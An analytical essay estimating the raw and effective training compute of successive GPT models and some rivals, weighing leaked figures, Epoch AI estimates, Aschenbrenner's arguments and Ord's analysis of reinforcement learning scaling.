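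Most of the increase in compute came from higher spending rather than better chips. The spreadsheet with the 325x figure lists about $40,000 for GPT-2 and $2 million for GPT-3, so spending rose 50x while compute rose 75x.

By 2020, researchers also had better reasons to spend the money. Kaplan and colleagues had found that prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, and Brown and colleagues relied on this work when they chose to make GPT-3 so large. Other researchers had argued against continuing to scale up, because a recent doubling in model size had improved results by only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3 beat the previous record on that test by 8 percentage points without seeing any worked examples.

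GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but only about 10 times as many as the largest comparable model, because other developers had released language models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters after GPT-2. A cap that compared each model with the best existing model from any developer would therefore have restricted GPT-3 less than one that compared it with GPT-2.

Aschenbrenner calls the unused capacity an "overhang", which let OpenAI go from a modest experiment to a datacenter-scale run. A developer can use an overhang like this only once. He writes that OpenAI needed an entirely new and much bigger cluster for GPT-4.

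## From GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the published totals since GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 33 months after GPT-3, and kept its size and training compute secret. Outside estimates centre on 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67 times GPT-3's training compute, with a plausible range of 27x to 133x. Better methods mattered more in this step than between GPT-2 and GPT-3. They probably multiplied effective compute by another 10 to 20 times, which makes the whole step very roughly 1,000x. GPT-3.5, which came in between, covered part of that increase.

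### Estimating a secret number

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 doesn't include a parameter count, architecture diagram or training compute figure, as Papernotes' *GPT-4 Technical Report* points out. Most of what outsiders believe about the model comes from a leak. Patel and Wong (2023) described the model in detail in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, written for paying subscribers to their newsletter, SemiAnalysis. They said their information came from many sources. The details were on Twitter within a day.

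The leak contains enough to estimate the compute from the hardware. According to Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leaked details, OpenAI ran about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and 32% to 36% of their capacity went to useful work. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the midpoints give:

25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

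The low and high ends of the leaked figures give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵.

The same leak also allows an estimate from parameters and tokens. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture-of-experts model, so only the parts that each token passes through count. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists 1.8 trillion parameters in total, mostly in 16 experts of about 111 billion each, and 13 trillion training tokens. Each token uses two experts, or 222 billion parameters:

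6 × (2.22 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) = 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is a little low because it leaves out the parts of the network that all tokens share. If those have about 54 billion parameters, the total comes to 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the leak.

The match shows that the leak is coherent, but it can't confirm the leak, because both sets of numbers come from the same people and other versions were circulating. A rumour from two weeks earlier described eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, which would give an estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵ if each token used two of them. The LifeArchitect page *GPT-4* puts the training data at 16 trillion tokens, which would raise any of these figures by about a quarter.

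Epoch AI estimates from hardware and training time that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and labels the figure "low-precision". The estimate also relies on secondhand reporting. Slightly more independent evidence comes from Inflection, another AI company, which said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as its predecessor, 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵. But Inflection was also an outsider, and may have relied on the same rumours as everyone else.

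The usual range, 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, appears in Situational Awareness, where Aschenbrenner credits it to Epoch AI. Modest disagreement about the hardware can produce a range that wide. Outside estimates of the number of chips range from 10,000 to 25,000, and Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% utilisation typical of large training runs. Running 10,000 chips for 100 days at 30% utilisation gives 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while running 25,000 chips for 120 days at 50% gives 4.0 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI may have arrived at its range differently. Dividing by GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP gives a central ratio of 67x, or 1.8 OOMs, and a range of 27x to 133x.

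Epoch AI is much more cautious in its database guide, which gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate that could be off by 31x in either direction. That range seems too wide for GPT-4. At the leaked utilisation, 25,000 A100s would have needed almost eight years to reach the top of the range and three days to reach the bottom.

### Where the extra compute came from

By a commonly used account, GPT-3 trained on 10,000 V100 chips for 14.8 days. Compared with the leaked figures for GPT-4, the increase has three factors. OpenAI used about 16 times as many chip-days for GPT-4, each A100 was 2.5 times as fast as a V100, and utilisation rose from about 20% to 34%, or 1.7x. Their product is about 68x.

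The FLOP figure already includes the gain in utilisation, so adding it to the algorithmic multiplier too would be the double counting Byrnes warned about.

This step also took a lot more hardware. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the chips and other equipment used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. With that price spread over the equipment's useful life, and energy included, the final training run cost an estimated $40 million. Such estimates are usually accurate only to within a factor of three or four, partly because the number of chip-hours is so uncertain. Including experiments, the hardware cost of developing each model rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, and the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284.

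Nearly all of the extra compute went into training on more text. According to the leaked figures, the number of training tokens rose 43x, while the number of parameters used per token rose only about 1.6x, from 175 billion to roughly 276 billion.

### How much the methods added

Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time implies that better methods contributed a multiplier of 2^(33/8), or about 17x, over the 33 months between the two releases. Their 5-to-14-month interval gives a range of 5x to 97x. Multiplying 17x by the central estimate of compute growth gives a step of about 1,200x, or 3.1 OOMs. If the estimates for compute and methods are both off in the same direction, the step could be as small as 140x or as large as 13,000x.

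GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, though, seven months before its release, according to Cottier and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's technical report. A fair comparison also moves GPT-3's date back, because it too must have finished training before it was published. Where Cottier and colleagues don't know the dates, they assume 60 days between the end of training and publication, which would mean GPT-3 finished training in about April 2020.

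| Period | Months | Multiplier (range) | Step at 67x compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-3 to release of GPT-4 | 33 | 17x (5x to 97x) | 1,200x |
| Release of GPT-3 to end of GPT-4's training | 26 | 9.5x (3.6x to 37x) | 640x |
| End of GPT-3's training to end of GPT-4's training | 28 | 11x (4x to 49x) | 760x |

The last row is the most consistent comparison. Using it lowers the central estimate by about a third, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the halving time.

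The alternative is to list the improvements that GPT-4 probably used and multiply their gains. The best documented is the Chinchilla correction, named after a model that DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. DeepMind found that the best way to use more compute is to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, keeping about 20 tokens per parameter. With 100 times the compute, a developer should train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much text.

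GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the same compute could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. DeepMind published its results in the spring of 2022, and GPT-4's training started that May, according to the LifeArchitect page, so OpenAI had just enough time to use them. OpenAI could also have reached the same conclusion independently. The leaked GPT-4 figures imply about 47 tokens per parameter counting only the parameters in use, or 7 counting all of them. DeepMind's rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it doesn't settle which count is right.

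Aschenbrenner estimates the gain from Chinchilla at 3x or more at GPT-3's scale, and higher for larger models. Ho and colleagues estimate it at 2x to 4x.

Mixture of experts is another likely source of gains. Patel and Wong explain that OpenAI wanted to scale up 100x from GPT-3 but couldn't afford to run an ordinary Transformer that large. To generate each token, the chips have to load every parameter in use from memory, which for an ordinary trillion-parameter model is too slow to keep up with a fast reader. A mixture-of-experts model can store more than a trillion parameters and load only a fraction of them. It also tends to learn more from the same training compute. Papers report training compute savings of 4x to 7x, but one experiment at Meta found that the advantage shrinks as models grow.

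Developers had also made many small changes to the Transformer and its training recipe. Aschenbrenner cites a comparison in which these changes together reduced the compute needed by 6x relative to a GPT-3-style model. But the largest models in that test had only 1.3 billion parameters, and gains this large often shrink at scale. One of the changes, a new way of encoding each token's position, seems to have made little difference in a larger model. Llama 65B, which used it, performed about as well as Chinchilla, which didn't, with nearly the same compute and almost the same recipe.

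The table's middle column follows an outside estimate from early 2024, which allows for some overlap between the improvements. The low and high columns combine that estimate's ranges with Ho and colleagues' range for Chinchilla.

| Improvement | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla split of parameters and tokens | 2x | 3x | 4x |
| Mixture of experts | 1.25x | 2.5x | 5x |
| Smaller changes to design and training recipe | 1.25x | 2.5x | 6x |
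| Product | 3x | 19x | 120x |

The middle product is very close to the 17x from the halving time, but this is partly luck. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the smaller changes GPT-4 used, and the table leaves out better data (2.2x in the same outside estimate) and anything OpenAI invented but didn't publish.

Still, an average rate of progress fits this step better than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because the Chinchilla correction came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A multiplier of 10x to 20x seems reasonable, which makes the total step about 700x to 1,300x.

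### The argument from prices

Aschenbrenner uses OpenAI's prices to estimate how much of the increase in effective compute came from better algorithms. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens at launch. GPT-4, a far better model, cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. From this he infers that better algorithms contributed perhaps half of the increase, measured in orders of magnitude.

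His reasoning starts from the Chinchilla rule, by which the number of parameters should grow with the square root of effective compute. The cost of generating a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so it should have grown at the same rate. Since the price stayed flat, better methods must have cancelled out the increase. Written as a formula, with the algorithmic multiplier reducing the cost of running the model as much as the cost of training it:

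price ratio = √(compute ratio × multiplier) ÷ multiplier

which rearranges to:

multiplier = compute ratio ÷ (price ratio)²

If the price didn't change, the multiplier would equal the compute ratio of 67x, and the whole step would be about 4,500x, or 3.7 orders of magnitude.

The result depends heavily on which prices are compared, because the price ratio is squared. By November 2022, OpenAI was selling its GPT-3 "Davinci" models, including the newest, for $20 per million tokens, a third of the launch price. GPT-4's output cost three times as much. The Decoder reports that, according to the leak, GPT-4 was also three times as expensive for OpenAI to run as the 175-billion-parameter Davinci. A price ratio of 3 reduces the multiplier to 67 ÷ 9 = 7.4x and the step to about 500x. Methods then account for about a third of the OOMs instead of half. Using GPT-4's input price, which was only 1.5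 times Davinci's, gives a multiplier of 30x and a step of 2,000x.

The baseline is also a problem because the argument assumes that both models had the right number of parameters for their compute. By the Chinchilla rule, GPT-3 had about 3.4 times too many, which made it unusually expensive to run and makes GPT-4 look cheap by comparison. Squaring this excess gives nearly 12x of apparent algorithmic progress, whereas direct estimates of the gain from Chinchilla scaling are 2x to 4x.

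Aschenbrenner calls his own calculation naive and oversimplified, and warns that some tricks make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train. He also notes that about a year after GPT-4's release, OpenAI was charging a sixth as much for input and a quarter as much for output at the same level of quality. Those cuts came after GPT-4, so they can't help measure the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The prices are equally compatible with algorithms accounting for half the gain, as he claims, or a third.

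### GPT-3.5 in between

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-3.5 before GPT-4, on the same supercomputer. In November 2022, it released a version of GPT-3.5 to customers as a "new GPT-3 model", so the names don't reliably show when the underlying model changed.

Redwood Research estimates the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (10x to 30x). If the whole step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 1,000x, that leaves 30x to 100x for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5.

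The smaller of these steps still made the model much more capable. On the Uniform Bar Exam for American lawyers, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test-takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth, according to Papernotes. Better post-training, which the effective-compute figures leave out, may explain some of the improvement.

### Two published totals

At least two people have estimated the total increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner gets 4.5 to 6 OOMs, or about 30,000x to 1,000,000x. The spreadsheet that gives 325x for GPT-2 to GPT-3 gives 948x for GPT-3 to GPT-4, for a total of about 308,000x, or 5.5 OOMs. In this comparison, the spreadsheet's algorithmic multipliers are its effective-compute steps divided by its compute ratios, and the ranges for Aschenbrenner's separate steps are calculated from his components.

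| | Situational Awareness | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's training compute | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| GPT-3's training compute | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-4's training compute | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 2 OOMs | 75x (1.9 OOMs) |
| Compute, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | about 1.5 to 2 OOMs | 67x (1.8 OOMs) |
| Methods, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | almost nothing | 4.3x (0.6 OOMs) |
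| Methods, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1 to 2 OOMs | 14x (1.2 OOMs) |
| Step, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 2 OOMs | 325x (2.5 OOMs) |
| Step, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.5 to 4 OOMs | 948x (3.0 OOMs) |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 308,000x (5.5 OOMs) |

The totals agree well, as expected, because they start from the same compute figures and use almost the same rate of progress. The spreadsheet uses 3x a year, the rate Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla also gives in a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 37). Aschenbrenner uses half an OOM a year, or 3.2x.

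The spreadsheet applies its rate of algorithmic gains to both steps. Aschenbrenner thinks that GPT-3 was a simple scale-up, so he puts all of his 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic gains between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He gets 2 OOMs from four years at half an OOM a year. The estimate of 1 OOM allows for GPT-3's lack of new methods and for GPT-4 finishing its training in 2022, which leaves closer to two years of progress.

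Both tallies are slightly inconsistent. Aschenbrenner says GPT-4 used 3,000x to 10,000x as much compute as GPT-2, but the bottom of his range for GPT-4 is only 2,000 times his figure for GPT-2. The spreadsheet's 948x corresponds to 29 months of progress at 3x a year, but the release dates it lists are 33 months apart, which would give about 1,370x. The 948x figure is arguably better, because 29 months is close to the 28 months between the estimated ends of training.

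If the spreadsheet's total were split into two equal steps, each would be 555x, and its projections for GPT-5 and later models assume roughly 500x per generation. That figure is a useful shorthand for people who would otherwise think of a generation as 100x in raw compute. It describes the past less well, because the two steps it is based on differ by a factor of three.

GPT-3's raw compute cancels out of the total, but uncertainty about GPT-2's raw compute still affects it. Multiplying a first step of 75x to 300x by a second step of 500x to 1,200x gives a total of about 40,000x to 360,000x, or 4.6 to 5.6 OOMs. That is inside Aschenbrenner's range, and the spreadsheet's figure is near the top of it.

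### Orders of magnitude of what?

One critic of Situational Awareness objected that it counts OOMs without making clear whether they are OOMs of compute, effective compute or the model's abilities. The critic called the OOM a "made up" unit, meaning that it is part of a story about exponential growth and doesn't correspond to anything measurable.

A commenter replied that Aschenbrenner does define his terms. He measures compute and algorithmic efficiency in the usual way, and adds a third category, "unhobbling", which covers improvements such as post-training and access to tools. He measures these by their compute-equivalent gain. The commenter admitted that this third category is hand-wavy. The critic answered that Aschenbrenner usually means all three together by "OOMs" (orders of magnitude), and that the combination can't be measured even if FLOP can.

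The reply is mostly right about the total from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The 4.5 to 6 OOMs include only compute and algorithmic efficiency, and Aschenbrenner lists unhobbling as an additional gain without giving it a number. The objection applies more to his broader claims about where AI is heading, which also rely on unhobbling.

But even algorithmic efficiency depends on the choice of test. If a developer adds a lot of computer code to the training data, the model will improve more on programming problems than on general knowledge, so the multiplier will be larger for programming. The calculation doesn't give a meaningful number for new kinds of ability. GPT-4 can interpret images, which GPT-3 could never have learned to do from text alone, however much compute OpenAI used, so the multiplier for that task would be infinite.

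Multiplying efficiency gains over several years may also overstate the total. Some improvements don't compound, because they only help at a certain scale or with data that later runs out. One sceptic thinks only about 1.5x a year persists over many orders of magnitude. That rate would give an efficiency gain of 5x between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-4, instead of the spreadsheet's 62x, and a total effective-compute increase of about 26,000x. This is probably too low for a period that includes Chinchilla, which may have been worth 3x or more by itself, but it's a fair reason not to extend the spreadsheet's rate far into the future.

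Equal numbers of OOMs also don't mean equal gains in ability. In tests by METR that Aschenbrenner cites, GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of multi-step computer tasks before post-training and 20% in the form that OpenAI released. Better post-training, tools and supporting software later raised the score to nearly 40%. All three results come from the same pre-trained model, so these gains add nothing to either tally.

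## From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, 29 months after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 probably used about 10 times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-5 probably used about 2.5 times GPT-4's, which would make it the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. The effective-compute step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 2.5x counting only training FLOP, about 30x when better pre-training methods are included, and about 300x when the gain from teaching the model to reason is also included.

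### How the hundredfold pattern ended

In an OpenAI video about GPT-4.5, one speaker describes a loose convention that each whole version number stands for a 100x increase, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the video. The usual estimates of the increase in raw compute are fairly close, at 75x for GPT-3 and 67x for GPT-4. A 100x increase over GPT-4 would have put GPT-5 at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

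OpenAI didn't have enough chips to train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. He thinks that even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip at the time, is about three times as fast as the A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would therefore take about 800,000 H100s if it lasted as long as GPT-4's, about three months. OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving its users, which by one estimate took 44% of its total compute.

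Continuing the pattern of a 100x larger model every two years would require capacity to grow 10x a year, which You calls unrealistic. With three years between models, the required growth falls to about 5x a year, which he considers ambitious but possible.

One speaker in the OpenAI video explains that the company was mostly short of compute up to GPT-4, but that some kinds of data became the tighter limit with GPT-4.5.

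By then there was also a way to improve models with less compute. In September 2024 OpenAI had announced o1, its first "reasoning model", which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who pointed out that o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems and concluded that pre-training wasn't the best use of compute in 2025. He added that pre-training would be worth scaling again once the easy gains in reasoning ran out.

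Version numbers are an imperfect guide to compute. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said that OpenAI originally intended the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed a big enough improvement across the board. If so, the name depended partly on the model's performance.

### Turning GPT-4.5's chips into FLOP

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The ends of each range are the 10th and 90th percentiles. The chip estimate is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona.

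An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. For utilisation, one can use the 33% reported for GPT-4 in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay on GPT-4.5. Multiplying the low inputs and the high inputs gives:

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 0.33 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 165 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 0.33 ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

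The geometric midpoints of the inputs, about 63,000 chips and 122 days, give 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 11x GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 5x to 24x.

This range is wider than Epoch AI's two original ranges because its low end combines the low values of both inputs and its high end combines the high values. If the number of chips and the length of the run are independent, an 80% range would be closer to 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 3.8 × 10²⁶, or about 6x to 19x GPT-4.

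Uncertainty about utilisation widens the range further, to between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if it was within the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. OpenAI had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters, which may have lowered utilisation. The total could be up to twice as high if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast as 16-bit.

Epoch AI has also published a much lower figure for GPT-4.5 in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, which lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3x GPT-4. That number seems to come from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its scores. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, and some errors were as large as 5x.

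The hardware estimate deserves more weight. Epoch AI used it to calculate GPT-4.5's cost because it had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the FLOP. The middle estimate is 185 million chip-hours, or about $370 million at $2 per chip-hour. That fits Epoch AI's expectation that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million to train.

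### What OpenAI meant by ten times

OpenAI staff also describe GPT-4.5 as a tenfold increase, but it's not obvious what they are counting.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave the most detailed explanation on launch day in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*. He said OpenAI can predict the gains from an order-of-magnitude improvement in training compute "and in efficiency improvements", and that the model matched what one would expect of a GPT-4.5. Read literally, this means 10x the effective compute. But Chen was speaking informally and could also have meant 10x the compute with efficiency gains on top.

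Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the video that OpenAI needed more compute than one cluster could provide because it was "aiming for another 10x jump". That 10x sounds more like raw compute. An automated summary of the same video, Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, gives the goal as a model "10 times smarter" than GPT-4, which isn't a measure of compute.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), attributes the model to more compute and data, "along with architecture and optimization innovations". It also says that each new order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities, but it gives no FLOP figure.

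We can check the two readings against the hardware. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and GPT-4.5 probably finished in September 2024, 25 months later. An 8-month halving time gives an algorithmic multiplier of 2^(25/8), or 8.7x. If the total increase in effective compute was only 10x, raw compute would have grown by just 1.15x, to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 33% utilisation, 40,000 H100s could supply that much compute in 20 days.

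So Epoch AI's cluster estimate, an 8-month halving time and a 10x increase in effective compute can't all be right. The conflict mostly goes away if methods improved more slowly. At 1.5x a year, they would have contributed 2.3x, which leaves 4.3x for raw compute, or 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only a little below the bottom of the hardware range.

Prices offer some support for slow progress. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, both 2.5 times GPT-4's launch prices. Applying Aschenbrenner's price argument to a 10x increase in compute gives an algorithmic multiplier of 10 ÷ 2.5² = 1.6x, and a total step of 16x. But Kahn reports that OpenAI was so short of capacity that it delayed GPT-4.5's release to most users, so the price may have reflected scarcity as well as the cost of running the model.

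The raw-compute reading still fits better. It matches the middle of the hardware estimate. OpenAI's convention of 100x per whole version number also matches the raw ratios for GPT-3 and GPT-4 much better than the effective ratios, which were roughly 300x and 1,000x. Under that convention, a half step is 10x, since two 10x increases make 100x. If GPT-4.5 used 10 times GPT-4's raw compute, then with an 8-month halving time its effective compute was about 70 to 90 times GPT-4's, depending on whether one counts from release dates or from the ends of training.

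### GPT-5's smaller budget

Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it thinks the true figure is probably under 10²⁶ FLOP. By this estimate, GPT-5 used about 2.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4, and probably less than 5 times as much.

This judgement rests on little direct evidence, since OpenAI hasn't published the size of the model or the cluster, but it would be in line with other leading models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years at less than 3x GPT-4's training compute. Another rough check starts from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that the reasoning models OpenAI built on it took up to 30% more compute, which would bring the total to as much as 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

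Epoch AI explains the smaller budget with an example in which a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the developer could match that performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The total training cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million.

That explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or keep training a smaller model until it had used as much compute. Epoch AI's answer is that OpenAI was in a hurry, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt many problems, so each experiment takes more time and compute on a larger model. Collecting good problems also takes time.

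A much higher figure is possible. A commenter on *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* imagined a GPT-5 with 250 billion active parameters that OpenAI pre-trained on 300 trillion tokens, far more than usual, and then trained with reinforcement learning for as much chip time again. The commenter called that many tokens unlikely. Such a model could have cost about $1 billion. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, pre-training alone would take 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 23x GPT-4.

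The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's overall spending on research and development compute was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, some of that model's compute could arguably be included in the total too.

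### xAI and Anthropic

Other developers did not follow OpenAI's hundredfold pattern. xAI used much more compute for Grok 3, released in February 2025, than OpenAI did for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and rates the figure as high-precision. Its estimate for Grok-2 is 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so raw compute rose about 15x in one generation.

Grok 4 followed in July 2025, and estimates for it vary more. Transformer mentions a claim that xAI reached 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls it dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 10²⁶. At $2 per H100-hour and 33% utilisation, Epoch AI's figure of $500 million would buy about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chart from xAI's launch video shows about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, which would make the total about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP if pre-training was as large as Grok 3's.

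Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the same month as Grok 3, is at the other extreme of training compute. Anthropic has said that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Epoch AI estimates from the cost that training used 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

The ratios in this table all use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The figures for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are the calculations above.

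| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ (1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶) | 1.7x (0.6x to 5x) | Anthropic's remarks about cost |
| GPT-5 | 5 × 10²⁵, probably under 10²⁶ | 2.5x, probably under 5x | Epoch AI's judgement |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ (1.0 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶) | 11x (5x to 24x) | Chips and length of run |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 23x | Chips, training time and xAI's statements |
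| Grok 4 | 3 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ | 15x to 45x | Cost, and xAI's chart |

Grok 4 wasn't clearly better than GPT-5, despite using perhaps 6 to 18 times as much compute. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, because money is easier to get than better algorithms. Raw compute had become a poor way to rank the leading models.

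### Two ways to count post-training

Reasoning models made both effects of post-training, the compute it uses and the efficiency it adds, harder to ignore.

Until about 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, so leaving post-training out changed the total by 1%. Post-training's share then rose quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training 10x every four months, but doubts that this could go on for much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up most of the budget.

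In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a rough idea of how far OpenAI had scaled reinforcement learning. In his example, reinforcement learning raises total training compute to 1.01 times pre-training compute for o1 and 1.1 times for its successor, o3. He thinks GPT-5 may have used 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which in his example would match pre-training compute and bring the total to 2 times pre-training. Ord doubts that OpenAI had quite reached that point.

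If only half of GPT-5's estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP had gone into pre-training, that would have been 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, barely more than GPT-4 used over two years earlier.

The other effect is the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 10x more pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and on MATH and Mock AIME (competition mathematics). More pre-training compute reliably raises benchmark scores, so the gap between the two models' scores can be converted into an amount of compute.

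Working step by step helps a lot in these subjects, but the gain can be much smaller elsewhere. In OpenAI's own tests, o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87% on a mathematics competition and GPT-4.5 scored 37%, but GPT-4.5 did slightly better on a multilingual test of general knowledge. Epoch AI describes its 10x as a rough estimate from limited data and says the size of the effect depends on the benchmark.

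According to Aschenbrenner's summary, the earlier survey by Davidson and colleagues found gains of 5x to 30x on many benchmarks. The 10x estimate for reasoning is within that range, but the survey covered a mixture of techniques, so it doesn't confirm the estimate.

Part of the 10x also comes from running the model for longer on each query. Epoch AI attributes only about half of the benefit to training. Half of 10x, in orders of magnitude, is about 3x.

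### Ord's case against reinforcement learning

Ord goes further, arguing that most of the gains from reasoning models come from longer thinking and that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to turn training compute into ability.

His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. When the model thought for 100 times as long, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the second line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much compute.

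A later graph for o3 fits this. The score on another version of AIME rose from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000x. o3 had 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, but Ord found that o1 needed only about three times as many thinking tokens to get the same score. He measured a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 on two other benchmarks.

To compare this with pre-training, he uses two earlier studies which found that a 100x increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000x increase in thinking. Because reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking does, matching a 100x increase in pre-training would take about 1,000,000x more reinforcement learning. Written as a formula:

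equivalent increase in pre-training = (increase in reinforcement learning)^(1/3)

A 10x increase in reinforcement learning is then worth only 2.2x in pre-training.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile while it used only a tiny share of training compute. By Ord's figures, the 10x increase from o1 to o3 multiplied total training compute by only about 1.1. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another 10x increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each 10x after that multiplies it by nearly 10. Ord estimates that by late 2025 developers had scaled up reinforcement learning by about 1,000,000x while at most doubling their total training compute. Doing that again would take 1,000,000 times the total.

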